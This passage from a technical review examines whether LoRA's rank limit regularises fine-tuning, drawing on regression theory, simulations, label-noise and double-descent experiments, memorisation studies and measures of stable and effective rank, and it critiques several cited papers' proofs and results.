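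These figures are approximations for large n, and 300 examples are not many for 100 features. If the features follow a normal distribution, a more accurate calculation gives errors of about 6.3 and 0.8. Adding the noise to these errors gives the losses below.

| Method | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning of the head | 8.3 | 18.8 |
| LoRA, rank 5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |

LoRA has a higher training loss than full fine-tuning but a lower held-out loss, so it acts as a regulariser here. Full fine-tuning reduces its training loss well below the noise level of 12.5, which it can only do by fitting noise.

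The benefit depends on the amount of data and on the choice of rank. Suppose that the five nonzero singular values of Δ* are 3, 2.5, 2, 1 and 1. A rank-3 update has to leave out the last two, which adds 1² + 1² = 2 to its error. The large-n formulas give these approximate errors:

| Examples | Full fine-tuning | Rank 5 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
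| 600 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 2,400 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The rank-5 update stays ahead in every row, but its lead falls from about 7 points to less than half a point at 2,400 examples, which would be hard to notice next to unavoidable noise of 12.5. The rank-3 update beats full fine-tuning when examples are scarce, but its bias never shrinks, so it loses from about 570 examples onwards. *ROSA* (2024), which proposes training a series of different low-rank updates, also proves that LoRA's rank limit can hurt on a simple regression task.

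Too high a rank does less harm in this example. Rank 10 has 1,400 free values, which suggests an error of about 1.2 at 300 examples. The actual error would be somewhat higher, because least squares fits its spare directions to the strongest patterns in the noise, but still far below 4.2.

Full fine-tuning has no regularisation in the worked example, but *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) compares the two methods for linear classification with a penalty on each. Full fine-tuning has a penalty on the squared size of the update, while LoRA has a rank limit and a penalty on the sum of the update's singular values, called the nuclear norm. In the worked example, even the best squared penalty would lower the error of full fine-tuning only from 4.2 to about 3.5. With uncorrelated features, such a penalty shrinks the useful change and the noise by the same proportion, whereas a rank limit can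 discard directions that contain only noise. A rank limit therefore has an advantage over ordinary shrinkage, as long as Δ* has a low rank. If the data mix groups of tasks that need different changes, the combined change may have a higher rank, and the best rank for the adapter may also be higher.

### Simulations and small networks

Terry Ma simulated the regression model with the same p, q and noise variance, using 150, 300 and 600 examples and averaging over 200 trials. When the true rank was 5, LoRA's error was lowest near rank 5. It was lower than full fine-tuning's error at every sample size, and the gap was largest with 150 examples.

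A second set of simulations used updates of full rank, which was 50, with each singular value a fixed fraction of the one before. Rank 1 gave the lowest error when the fraction was 0.3, and the best rank rose to 2, 3 and 8 as the fraction rose to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The best rank for an adapter can therefore be far below the rank of the ideal update. The best rank depends on how many directions are strong enough to stand out from the noise. At n = 300, noise alone gives the full estimate singular values of up to about 0.5, and true directions much weaker than that are hard to recover. More data lowers this noise level and makes a higher rank worthwhile.

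Tests on real networks support the theory much less clearly. In the test closest to the theory, Terry Ma took a small network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, froze its 256 features and retrained the head on the digits 5 to 9. The head has 10 outputs, so a rank limit of 10 or more has no effect. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Examples per digit | Full fine-tuning of the head | Rank 2 | Rank 5 | Rank 10 |
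|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.7 | 49.3 | 74.4 | 78.4 |
| 50 | 88.1 | 49.1 | 82.7 | 86.2 |
| 100 | 90.8 | 67.5 | 88.9 | 90.3 |

Both ranks low enough to limit the update did worse than full fine-tuning, and the gap was largest with few examples, where the theory predicts a gain. The limit probably had little to improve here, because nearly all the labels in this dataset are correct, which leaves little noise to remove, and because with only 10 outputs a rank-5 update still has about half as many free values as the full head.

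The other test applied LoRA to the attention matrices in the last block of DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained it to sort news articles into four categories. With 16 examples per category, rank 1 scored 49.1 per cent and full fine-tuning of the same matrices scored 39.1. However, rank 4 scored 35.4 and rank 16 scored 43.3, so the scores showed no clear trend with rank and may largely reflect chance. With 256 examples per category, full fine-tuning scored 88.6 and LoRA scored at most 85.6. This fits the prediction that the benefit fades as data increase, but all runs lasted four passes through the data, and LoRA may have needed more. Terry Ma presents the experiment as exploratory.

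### Choosing the rank

Because reduced-rank regression is an old problem, methods for choosing the rank already exist. Terry Ma tried four of them in the simulation with true rank 5:

- Validation picks the rank with the lowest error on held-out data.
- Spectral thresholding keeps the singular values that exceed what noise alone would produce.
- The Akaike criterion (AIC) adds a penalty to the training error for each free value.
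- The Bayesian criterion (BIC) does the same with a larger penalty.

With 2,400 examples, the first three methods typically chose rank 5. BIC typically chose rank 3 because its penalty per free value was almost six times that of AIC. Validation is the easiest of the four to apply to a real network because it doesn't require estimating the noise or counting free values.

Arunan J attempts a more general theory of the best rank r for a d by d update whose true rank is r*. If r is below r*, the missing directions cause an error that more data cannot remove. If r is above r*, plain minimisation of the training loss has an error of order rd/n, so each additional direction increases it. In the limit of plentiful data, the best rank is therefore r*. When data are scarce, a lower rank can be better, as the simulations with slowly falling singular values show.

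Arunan J also analyses a method whose error does not grow with excess rank. It adds a nuclear-norm penalty to the loss, which pushes weak singular values to zero, and then truncates the result to rank r. According to Theorem 4, its error is of order r*·d/n (up to logarithmic factors) for any r of at least r*. In a simulation with d = 64, a true rank of 4 and 2,000 examples, the error of the unpenalised method rose from 0.33 at rank 4 to 1.83 at rank 32, while that of the penalised method stayed at 0.27.

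However, Theorem 4 conflicts with the paper's lower bound, Theorem 2. According to Theorem 2, no method that produces updates of rank at most r can guarantee an error below order rd/n, even if the true rank, r*, is much smaller. With r* = 1 and r = 64, the two theorems differ by a factor of 64. The mistake is in the proof of Theorem 2, which builds its hard cases from targets of rank r instead of rank r*. The bound is therefore sound only when r = r*. It cannot be right as stated, because a method allowed to produce an update of rank 64 can also produce one of rank 1. A limit above the true rank therefore adds error when the model is fitted without a penalty, but this extra error is avoidable.

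This distinction matters in practice because LoRA is often trained with weight decay. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove that, under the same rank limit, the loss has the same minimum with a squared penalty on the two adapter matrices as with a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. LoRA with such a squared penalty is therefore close to the nuclear-norm method, which tolerates excess rank, so setting r too high may do little harm if the penalty is strong enough.

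Arunan J also trained two real small language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, at eight ranks from 1 to 128, with 500 examples and seven random seeds for each rank. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC). The table shows the validation loss at some of the ranks.

| Rank | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, MRPC | RoBERTa, SST-2 |
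|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.403 | 0.601 | 0.440 |
| 8 | 0.385 | 0.584 | 0.326 |
| 16 | 0.386 | 0.636 | 0.299 |
| 32 | 0.400 | 0.574 | 0.271 |
| 64 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.319 |
| 128 | 0.519 | 0.637 | 0.642 |

Arunan J describes all three curves as U-shaped, rising where the rank is too low or too high. RoBERTa's curve fits this description well. DistilBERT's losses on MRPC move up and down with no clear shape, and on SST-2 they barely change between ranks 1 and 64. Most of the evidence that excess rank does harm comes from rank 128, where RoBERTa's accuracy also fell to 64.8 per cent, from 90.0 per cent at rank 32.

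Unstable training may also have caused that collapse, instead of overfitting. Arunan J used the same learning rate at every rank and set α equal to r, so the multiplier α/r was always 1. The product of the two matrices is a sum of r terms, so many more terms change at each step at rank 128 than at rank 1, which can move the weights too far and make training unstable. A low training loss at rank 128 would point to overfitting and a high one to instability, but the paper gives only validation results. It also has no runs with full fine-tuning, so the curves cannot show whether LoRA at its best rank would have done better than full fine-tuning.

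### Beyond a single linear layer

Zindari, Mulayoff and Stich (2026), in *LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning*, compare the two methods in linear regression by their excess risk, the amount by which a model's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable. They find conditions in which LoRA has the lower excess risk, both when there are more examples than unknowns and when there are fewer. Their theory predicts this advantage when the difference between the pretraining task and the new task is effectively low-rank. It also explains why a very small rank can improve test accuracy even though it limits what the model can express. Their experiments on practical tasks support these results.

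*S²FT* (2024) bounds the error from adapting one layer inside a network, again dividing it into bias and variance. One part of the bias is the error that would remain after full fine-tuning of that layer. The other part is proportional to the share of the necessary directions that the adapter lacks, and it disappears once the rank r is high enough.

LoRA usually adapts many layers at once, and the exact solution does not apply in that case. A change in one layer alters the features that reach the next, so fine-tuning is no longer a regression on fixed features. A change can also be split across several layers, and changes in different layers can cancel out. A rank limit on every matrix therefore does not put the same limit on how the model's outputs can change, and the error can no longer be calculated by counting free values.

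A large network can behave almost like a linear model if fine-tuning barely changes its weights. The linear model's features are the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how accurate this approximation is when a penalty keeps the weights close to their pretrained values, and tests the theory on LoRA. The regression argument is most credible for such small changes and least credible for tasks that require the model to learn new features.

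The exact solution also takes for granted that training finds the best update of rank r. Gradient descent on two matrices can get stuck at a worse one. For a single adapted matrix with weight decay, Zhang and colleagues prove that no such traps exist if

r/r* > (2δ/(1 − δ))²

Here r* is the rank of the best solution to the penalised problem, and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the curvature of the loss varies across low-rank directions. At δ = 0.5, an adapter with more than four times the rank of the solution is enough. Extra directions that look statistically wasteful can thus make training more reliable, which may be one reason why high ranks did well in Xin and colleagues' experiments. The regression theory also has no learning rate, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* lists the relationship between the learning rates of LoRA and full fine-tuning as an open problem.

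The worked example also leaves out the possibility that full fine-tuning can fit noise without much harm. In that example, the error of full fine-tuning grows steeply as the number of examples falls towards the number of features. With normally distributed features, it reaches about 25 at 150 examples. When there are fewer examples than features, gradient descent converges to the smallest update that fits the training data perfectly, and the error can fall again. If most of the variation in the features lies in a few directions and the rest is spread thinly over very many others, the update can absorb the noise in those weak directions, where it has little effect on predictions for new inputs. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. Where it occurs, there is little harmful noise for a rank limit to remove.

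*Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2026) studies linear regression on data with a few unusually strong directions. It finds that fitting the training data perfectly can have a benign, intermediate or catastrophic effect on generalisation, depending on how strong these directions are and how closely the pattern to be learned lines up with them. The case for a rank limit therefore depends on the structure of the data as well as the number of examples.

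*LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (Yueran Ma, 2026) partly supports the regression argument. It compares LoRA with direct training of the same matrices in four small image models, using 5,000 training examples with 20 per cent wrong labels. In three of the four models, rank 1 had a lower test loss than direct training, as expected if a tight rank limit removes noise. In one of these three, DeiT-Tiny, the test loss rose as the rank increased to 64, then slowly fell. It kept falling beyond rank 192, where the rank limit disappears and the regression formula predicts no further change.

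The number of trained values did not predict when DeiT-Tiny would fit its noisy labels either. The classification head alone has 19,300 values, almost four for every example, but with only the head trained, the model fitted 67 per cent of the labels.

Yueran Ma also ran the comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, with news articles and the same share of wrong labels. Direct training reached a test loss of 0.422, compared with 0.438 for the best adapter, which had rank 1,792, and 0.483 for the rank-1 adapter.

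## Whether a lower rank prevents memorising noise

A rank limit prevents overfitting only if a lower rank stops the adapter from fitting some of the errors in its training data, and if fitting fewer errors improves predictions on new data. Experiments mostly support the first condition, although the limit is much looser than simple counting suggests. The second holds for some models but not others.

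### Counting degrees of freedom

Steele (2026) argues in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* that low-rank adapters cannot memorise much. A rank-r update to a d by k matrix has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom, the same count as in the regression theory. Fitting a training example exactly places at least one condition on the update. If the examples outnumber the degrees of freedom, there must be some sets of labels that no rank-r update can fit.

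In the text experiments, Steele adapted 768 by 768 matrices in DistilBERT. At rank 8, each matrix has 8 × (768 + 768 − 8) = 12,224 degrees of freedom, about a tenth of the 120,000 labels in the standard training set of AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. But Steele adapted two matrices in each of the model's six layers, which gives 146,688 degrees of freedom in total. This is more than the number of labels, so the bound no longer rules out memorising noise.

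The bound is even weaker for larger models. A rank-16 update to a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 130,816 degrees of freedom. With four adapted matrices in each of 32 layers, as in Xin and colleagues' experiments on LLaMA-7B, the total is about 16.7 million at rank 16 and about a million at rank 1. Their largest training set had 75,600 examples, which would give only 7.6 million labels even if every answer were 100 tokens long and every token counted as a separate label. Adding up the layers is a rough guide, since Steele's theorem covers a single matrix, but a typical fine-tuning set is too small for the bound to matter.

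Steele acknowledges two further limits. The theorem guarantees only that some sets of labels cannot be fitted, and a particular dataset's labels, including its errors, may not be among them. The theorem also applies to exact outputs, but a classifier only has to give the chosen class the highest score, which is easier. For example, a linear classifier with 100 weights can fit half of all possible two-class labellings of 200 examples in general position.

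### Steele's label-noise experiments

Steele trained adapters of rank 2 to 64 for 50 passes on AG News, with up to 60 per cent of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. Every rank reached a training accuracy above 99 per cent when no labels were replaced. When many were replaced, ranks 2 and 4 stayed below 100 per cent, while ranks 32 and 64 came close to it even with 40 per cent of the labels wrong. Low-rank adapters memorised less in the same number of passes, which could reflect slower learning or a hard limit on how much they can memorise.

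In a separate sweep with 30 per cent wrong labels, the best rank was about 8. Steele's theory predicts that the best rank falls as noise increases. For the values that Steele considers typical of language and image tasks, raising the share of wrong labels from zero to 40 per cent would lower the best rank by only 7 to 11 per cent. Noise at that level is therefore a weak reason to choose a much smaller adapter.

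Steele also proposes finding wrong labels by training two adapters, one of rank 4 and one of rank 16, and flagging the examples that the rank-16 adapter fits much better. On AG News with 30 per cent wrong labels, this method reached an F1 score of 91.1 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that are flagged. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the method scored 64.9.

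These scores would be good evidence that rank 16 memorises labels that rank 4 cannot, but some of the reported results contradict the method. Raising the flagging threshold can only reduce the number of flagged examples, but in Steele's results the share of wrong labels found rises from 65 to 97 per cent as the threshold goes from 0.1 to 0.6. Either the rule or the results must contain a mistake.

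The classification results also do not show whether a lower rank prevents memorising noise. Ordinary training reached 91.5 per cent accuracy on AG News with 30 per cent of the labels wrong, which was as good as the proposed method. But Steele did not test full fine-tuning, so the robustness could come from the pretrained model or the short training (10 passes) rather than the low rank.

Steele offers another explanation, based on timing. With a rank-8 adapter on AG News, the loss on correctly labelled examples fell early, while the loss on wrongly labelled ones levelled off before it fell. Stopping early would therefore avoid much of the memorisation at any rank. Steele also observed that memorisation began sooner at higher ranks, and says the theory predicts this. But the theorem's formula implies that it should begin later, because the formula divides by the strength of the weakest pattern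 the adapter can learn, and that pattern is weaker at higher ranks.

### Double descent

In many models, test error falls as capacity grows, rises to a peak at roughly the point where the model can first fit all its training data, and then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. It differs from the traditional view that test error follows a U-shape, falling as the model learns real patterns and then rising as it fits noise.

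Yueran Ma illustrates it with a linear regression that has 2,000 weights and 200 training examples. Training can change the weights only along k randomly chosen directions, so k plays the part of the rank. Suppose that the noise variance is 1 and that the pretrained weights start at a squared distance of 0.25 from the ideal ones. The paper's formulas then give these expected errors:

| Trainable directions | Error |
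|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 1.5 |
| 190 | 26 |
| 2,000 | 0.34 |

With close to 200 directions, a model has hardly any freedom in how it fits 200 examples. Matching their noise takes large weight changes, which ruin predictions on new data. With 2,000 directions, gradient descent finds the perfect fit with the smallest weight changes, which does much less damage to those predictions.

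In this example, the error after the second descent is still above its starting value of 0.25 because the pretrained weights were already good. If their squared distance from the ideal were 4, training all 2,000 directions would lower the error to about 3.7. Memorising noise is therefore more likely to leave a strong pretrained model worse than it started. The example uses random directions, whereas LoRA learns its own, so we cannot use it to predict the best rank for a real adapter.

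### Test loss as the rank grows

Yueran Ma's main experiment, on the image model DeiT-Tiny, shows how far this applies to LoRA. The experiment used 5,000 training images from 100 classes, and 20 per cent of the images had wrong labels. All runs in the table lasted 40 passes through the training images. At rank 192, LoRA no longer limits the rank of the weight update.

| Rank | Training accuracy (%) | Test loss | Test accuracy (%) |
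|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (classification head only) | 66.5 | 1.71 | 57.1 |
| 1 | 74.6 | 1.57 | 60.4 |
| 8 | 88.7 | 1.74 | 57.1 |
| 24 | 99.9 | 2.00 | 53.7 |
| 64 | 100 | 2.10 | 53.9 |
| 192 | 100 | 2.07 | 55.4 |
| 768 | 100 | 1.95 | 57.5 |

A model that predicted every true label would have a training accuracy of 80 per cent. The rank-8 adapter reached 88.7 per cent, so it must have memorised at least 435 of the 1,000 wrong labels. Adapters of rank 24 and above memorised nearly all of them, and the test loss peaked at rank 64.

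Raising the rank to 768 reversed only 28 per cent of the rise in test loss between ranks 1 and 64, and the adapter then had more than five times as many trained values as the matrices it adapted. The pattern was similar with labels from human annotators, about 40 per cent of which were wrong. With these labels, the test loss was lowest at rank 1 (1.74), peaked at rank 64 (2.41) and was still 2.35 at rank 384.

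With correct labels, higher ranks did much less harm. The test loss still rose from 1.19 at rank 1 to 1.52 at rank 192, but accuracy hardly changed (66.4 against 65.7 per cent). About half of the rise in loss came from overconfident predictions, which a simple rescaling of the model's outputs corrected. With 20 per cent wrong labels, the same correction removed only 17 per cent of the rise.

More data did not reduce the advantage of rank 1 either. With 2,500 training images, rank 64 had a test loss 0.41 higher than rank 1, and with 10,000 images the difference was 0.74. Under the regression theory, a rank limit should matter less with more examples. But each run made 40 passes through its data, so the larger dataset also meant more training steps, and it contained more wrong labels to memorise.

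Early stopping provided most of the protection that a low rank gave in the main experiment. Yueran Ma also chose the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point separately for each rank, using a validation set with correct labels. Training then stopped after about 12 passes at rank 1 and 3 passes at ranks 64 and above, before any adapter had fitted all its training data. The gap in test loss between the best and worst ranks shrank from 0.53 to 0.16, although rank 1 remained best.

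High ranks affected two language models differently when each was trained on 5,000 AG News examples, 20 per cent of them wrongly labelled. In GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, test accuracy fell from 89.4 per cent at rank 8 to 80.5 per cent at rank 768, where the adapter fitted nearly all its training labels. In Qwen2.5-7B, test loss peaked at rank 64 (0.538) but by rank 448 had fallen slightly below its value at rank 1.

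Training the same Qwen matrices directly gave the lowest test loss of all, but the model also fitted every wrong label. Its test accuracy was 87.2 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent for the rank-1 adapter, which reached only 80.7 per cent on the training data. Here, the model that memorised more noise predicted new articles better. Preventing memorisation is therefore not enough to improve generalisation, because a very low rank can also keep a model from learning useful patterns.

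In *LoRA-GGPO*, Chang, Guo and colleagues (2025) also report double descent in LoRA. They suggest that the low rank restricts what the model can express, and that the model then overfits by settling in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. Their method adds random noise to the weights during training to steer the model towards flatter regions. However, their plots track the loss over training steps at a fixed rank of 8, so they don't show how rank affects it.

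Their method's benchmark gains also seem to come more from fixing undertraining than from reducing overfitting. On MRPC, the sentence-matching task, ordinary LoRA scored 68.4 per cent and their method scored 86.8. Always answering that the sentences match scores about 68 per cent on the validation set, so the ordinary adapter had probably learned almost nothing.

### Repeated text in language models

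Language models can also memorise correct text, such as a patient's medical record. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*. They mixed real medical records into three sets of medical questions and answers, and included 30 per cent of the records ten times each. After fine-tuning, they gave the model the start of a record and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens.

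Most of Bossy and colleagues' experiments used federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. Three participants each held a different dataset and trained for five rounds of one pass each, so training included each duplicated record 50 times. LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten compared with full fine-tuning, with similar accuracy on medical questions. It also reduced memorisation when all the data was in one place. The researchers tuned the learning rates, which makes the comparison stronger than one using a single shared rate. The LoRA models still reproduced some records, and the researchers conclude that further privacy measures are needed.

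LoRA also memorises more as the rank rises, at least up to a point. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) measured memorisation by how well an attacker could tell whether a text had been in the training data. The attack worked better as the rank rose to about 50, then stopped improving. The paper attributes the plateau to the low intrinsic rank of the weight matrices. It rejects the idea that the adapter already had more trained values than the data required, but it does so by counting each token as 5,120 numbers. The training set had about 110,000 tokens to predict, while the adapter had some 52 million trained values at rank 50, so the rejected explanation remains plausible.

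Settings other than rank also affect memorisation. In tests on medical conversations, *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) links a larger α, the constant that scales the update, to more word-for-word copying. Comparing ranks can therefore mislead if the scale of the update changes with rank.

### Rank and the generalisation gap

Memorisation should widen the generalisation gap, but the gap is not always smallest at the lowest rank. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* measured the gap on two small tasks, with 1,120 and 360 training examples, and typically found it smallest at rank 16. Results on a third, larger task were similar. The gap was smaller where the loss surface was flatter around the trained weights, which suggests that rank affects the gap partly by changing the kind of solution that training reaches.

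Averaging the outputs of two adapters with a combined rank of 256 reduced the gap by 44 per cent, and using more adapters with the same combined rank reduced it further, so the total rank did not determine the gap. Averaging probably helps because separately trained adapters make partly different errors, which cancel out.

A smaller gap did not mean a better model either. QLoRA, which compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits, had a gap 34 per cent smaller on average than ordinary LoRA's. But its average test accuracy across all ten tasks in the study was 78.6 per cent, compared with 81.6 for LoRA and 84.6 for full fine-tuning. The compressed model probably fitted its training data less well.

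### When small adapters still overfit

Low rank suppresses memorisation best when the data contain random errors or repeated records, training makes several passes over the data, and the rank is too low for the adapter to fit those errors or repeats in that time. In a single pass, an adapter of any rank memorises little. Given enough training, even a rank-1 adapter can overfit. When Yueran Ma trained DeiT-Tiny for 80 passes, the rank-1 adapter reached a training accuracy of 88 per cent, so the adapter and classification head had together memorised at least 400 of the 1,000 wrong labels.

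Swin-Tiny, another image model, reached 99.2 per cent training accuracy at rank 1 after 40 passes, so it had memorised at least 960 of the wrong labels. It still had a lower test loss than at any higher rank or with direct training of the same matrices, so an inability to memorise cannot explain its advantage. Part of the advantage came from the shared learning rate, which was ten times too high for direct training. When each method used its own best rate, rank 1's lead in test loss shrank from 0.18 to 0.07.

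Low-rank adapters can also store a surprising amount of arbitrary information. In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for two models with 8 billion weights on phone-book entries, which have no general pattern to learn. The table shows the percentage of entries the models recalled exactly. MemFT, the team's own training method, concentrates on tokens to which the model still assigns a probability of one half or less.

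| Rank | Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B, MemFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 18.7 | 34.0 |
| 16 | 84.8 | 37.8 | 70.7 |
| 64 | 100 | 59.3 | 100 |

Recall rose steadily with rank, and *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) likewise finds that higher-rank adapters can store more before their performance drops. But MemFT roughly doubled Llama's recall at rank 16 without changing the number of degrees of freedom, so ordinary training had not reached the adapter's limit. Steele's low-rank adapters might also have memorised more labels with longer or better training.

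Researchers have also long criticised LoRA for overfitting at modest ranks. Mao, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Parameter Efficiency and Generalization in Large-Scale Models*, cite experiments by Qiang and colleagues in which LoRA's training loss kept falling while its test loss rose. Mao, Ping and colleagues' own remedy encourages adapters to use more of their available rank, the opposite of what one would expect if high rank were the main cause of overfitting.

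Systematic errors are a further risk because they can be as easy to learn as correct labels. If annotators regularly label business news about football clubs as sport, an adapter may need only one direction to learn the mistake. Steele tested only random errors and left other kinds to future work.

A rank limit also does not separate wrong labels from correct but unusual examples. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which the limited capacity of small adapters made them more robust to wrong labels but also hindered learning from correct ones. In mixed data, learning could suffer mainly on tasks or styles with few examples, because a pattern shared by few examples is hard to distinguish from noise.

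## How training shapes the update beyond its rank limit

LoRA differs from full fine-tuning in more than its rank limit. In Xin and colleagues' experiments, LoRA still scored differently from full fine-tuning at rank 4096, where the limit no longer applies. Part of the difference may come from training the update as a product of two matrices, which changes the path of gradient descent and tends to concentrate the update in a few directions. Researchers disagree about whether this concentration helps, and the most detailed results on mixed data suggest that it does not.

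### Gradient steps on a product

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapted matrix W′, and let s stand for α/r. With learning rate η, a step of direct training changes the matrix by −ηG. In LoRA, the gradients for the two factors are

sGAᵀ for B, and sBᵀG for A

Because B starts at zero, A has no gradient at the first step and only B changes. The update becomes −ηs²GAᵀA, which keeps only the part of G that acts on the r random input directions in A. From the second step on, both factors move, and each small step changes the update by about

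−ηs²(GAᵀA + BBᵀG)

Steps are therefore larger in directions where A or B is already large, so a direction that grows early goes on to grow faster.

Suppose that fine-tuning needs two independent changes, of sizes 10 and 1, and that the loss is half the squared error. Direct gradient descent closes the same fraction of each gap at every step, so both changes are half complete at the same time. If each change is instead a product w = ba, with b starting at 0 and a² at 0.1, then in the limit of small steps w grows at a rate of √(0.01 + 4w²) times the remaining gap. The small change is only 3 per cent complete when the large one is half complete, and it takes six times as long as the large one to get halfway. If a² starts at 1, it takes about three times as long, so the small change lags less as the starting values of A grow.

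Both changes eventually reach their full size in this example. The product form alters the result only if training stops early or the data allow several solutions.

*Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation*, by Yaras, Wang and colleagues, proves a stronger result for products of square matrices initialised as small multiples of orthogonal matrices. If the target has rank r*, learning in each factor is confined to a space of 2r* dimensions, however large the matrices are. Ordinary adapters are not initialised this way, and Balzano and colleagues caution that the theory of such low-rank effects is almost entirely limited to linear networks.

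Yaras and colleagues also tested a version of LoRA that multiplies three matrices instead of two on BERT, a small language model. With 1,024 training examples per task, it scored nearly 3 points higher than ordinary LoRA on average over eight language tasks. On a sentence-similarity task, its lead was largest with 16 examples. After training on 256 examples of that task, most of the three-matrix updates had ranks between 0 and 4, while every ordinary adapter used its full rank of 8. This is good evidence that a product of matrices can regularise, but the benefit came from adding the third matrix, and LoRA's usual two-matrix form overfitted.

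The equations above describe plain gradient descent, but most LoRA training uses AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter separately. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) examined single steps of a rank-128 adapter on GPT-2 Small. AdamW's steps were concentrated in fewer directions than those of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the singular values of each step.

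Any bias from the product form also depends on the optimiser, learning rates and starting values used to train the adapter. *ODELoRA* (2026) criticises standard optimisers for updating A and B separately, without regard to their product. LoRA+, as described by He and colleagues, gives B a learning rate 16 times that of A. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) finds that the nonzero starting values of A can destabilise training, and shrinks the weights to counter this.

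### Stable rank and effective rank

Stable rank and effective rank both measure how evenly an update uses its directions. If its singular values are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in descending order, then

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁²

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Two updates of rank 8 can differ greatly on both:

| Singular values | Rank | Stable rank | Effective rank |
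|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of size 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One of size 10, seven of size 1 | 8 | 1.07 | 4.4 |

Some papers compute the effective rank from squared singular values, which would give 1.4 for the second update. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore often not comparable. Neither measure depends on the overall size of an update, since doubling every singular value leaves both unchanged.

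*PoLAR* (Lion, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that one rank-32 update to Llama-2-7B had a stable rank of only 1.06, and that stable rank rarely exceeded 2 at any rank limit tested. Sawada and Goyal measured effective rank instead and found a less extreme pattern. On their three-domain mixture, effective rank averaged 3 at a rank limit of 4, 74 at a limit of 128 and 361 at a limit of 896.

### The case for a helpful bias

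Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, interpret this concentration as useful regularisation. They trained RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large on three language-understanding tasks, with ranks from 1 to the full dimension of each layer. For each configuration, they chose the learning rate between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² with the best validation score.

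The stable rank of the update grew much more slowly than the rank limit. Validation accuracy was high while the stable rank of the adapted matrix, W + ΔW, stayed close to that of the pretrained matrix. Accuracy fell once the adapted matrix's stable rank passed a threshold that varied with the task and model. Longer training moved the stable rank further from its pretrained value. Awofeso and colleagues conclude that LoRA works because an implicit low-rank bias keeps its updates small and aligned with the pretrained weights.

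Tuning the learning rate separately makes this result more convincing than a sweep at one shared rate. But the threshold applies to W + ΔW, so it reflects the size of the update as well as its evenness. Suppose the squared singular values of W sum to 5,000 and the largest singular value is 10, which gives a stable rank of 50. Adding an update at right angles to W, with squared singular values that sum to 500, raises the stable rank to 55 if the largest singular value stays at 10, whether the update uses 8 directions or 80. The fall in accuracy may therefore come from moving too far from the pretrained weights. The evidence for this is also only a correlation, since longer training can increase both the distance from those weights and overfitting.

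Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found no such threshold for the update itself in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B on hard maths problems and rewarded correct answers. At ranks 8, 64 and 256, the adapters had effective ranks of 4.7, 13.8 and 18.0 (computed from squares) and accuracies of 78.1, 73.1 and 2.3 per cent. But rank 64 also failed with larger batches, when its effective rank was only 8.9, and two other kinds of adapter trained successfully with much higher effective ranks. Kazakov and Javat used one learning rate for all ranks, so the failures probably reflect unstable training more than overfitting.

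### Spreading the update more evenly

If concentration protects against overfitting, then removing it should do harm. Sawada and Goyal's penalty on uneven updates tests this. It rewards a high value of

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)²/(σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

The effective rank is 8 for the even update in the example above and 1.1 for the lopsided one. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the three-part mixture. All columns except effective rank give perplexity, where lower is better. The training figure is a running average, and the maths and translation figures come from held-out examples.

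| Method | Effective rank | Training mixture | Maths | Translation | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 10 | 5.42 | 1.78 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 74 | 4.61 | 1.77 | 8.7 | 14.2 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 265 | 4.38 | 1.81 | 10.3 | 15.5 |
| LoRA, rank 896 | 361 | 4.77 | 1.93 | 15.0 | 19.6 |
| Rank 896, penalty weight 0.01 | 668 | 4.38 | 1.84 | 10.2 | 15.3 |
| Rank 896, penalty weight 0.1 | 888 | 4.53 | 1.83 | 9.5 | 14.6 |
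| Direct training | 844 | 5.64 | 1.82 | 9.2 | 16.6 |

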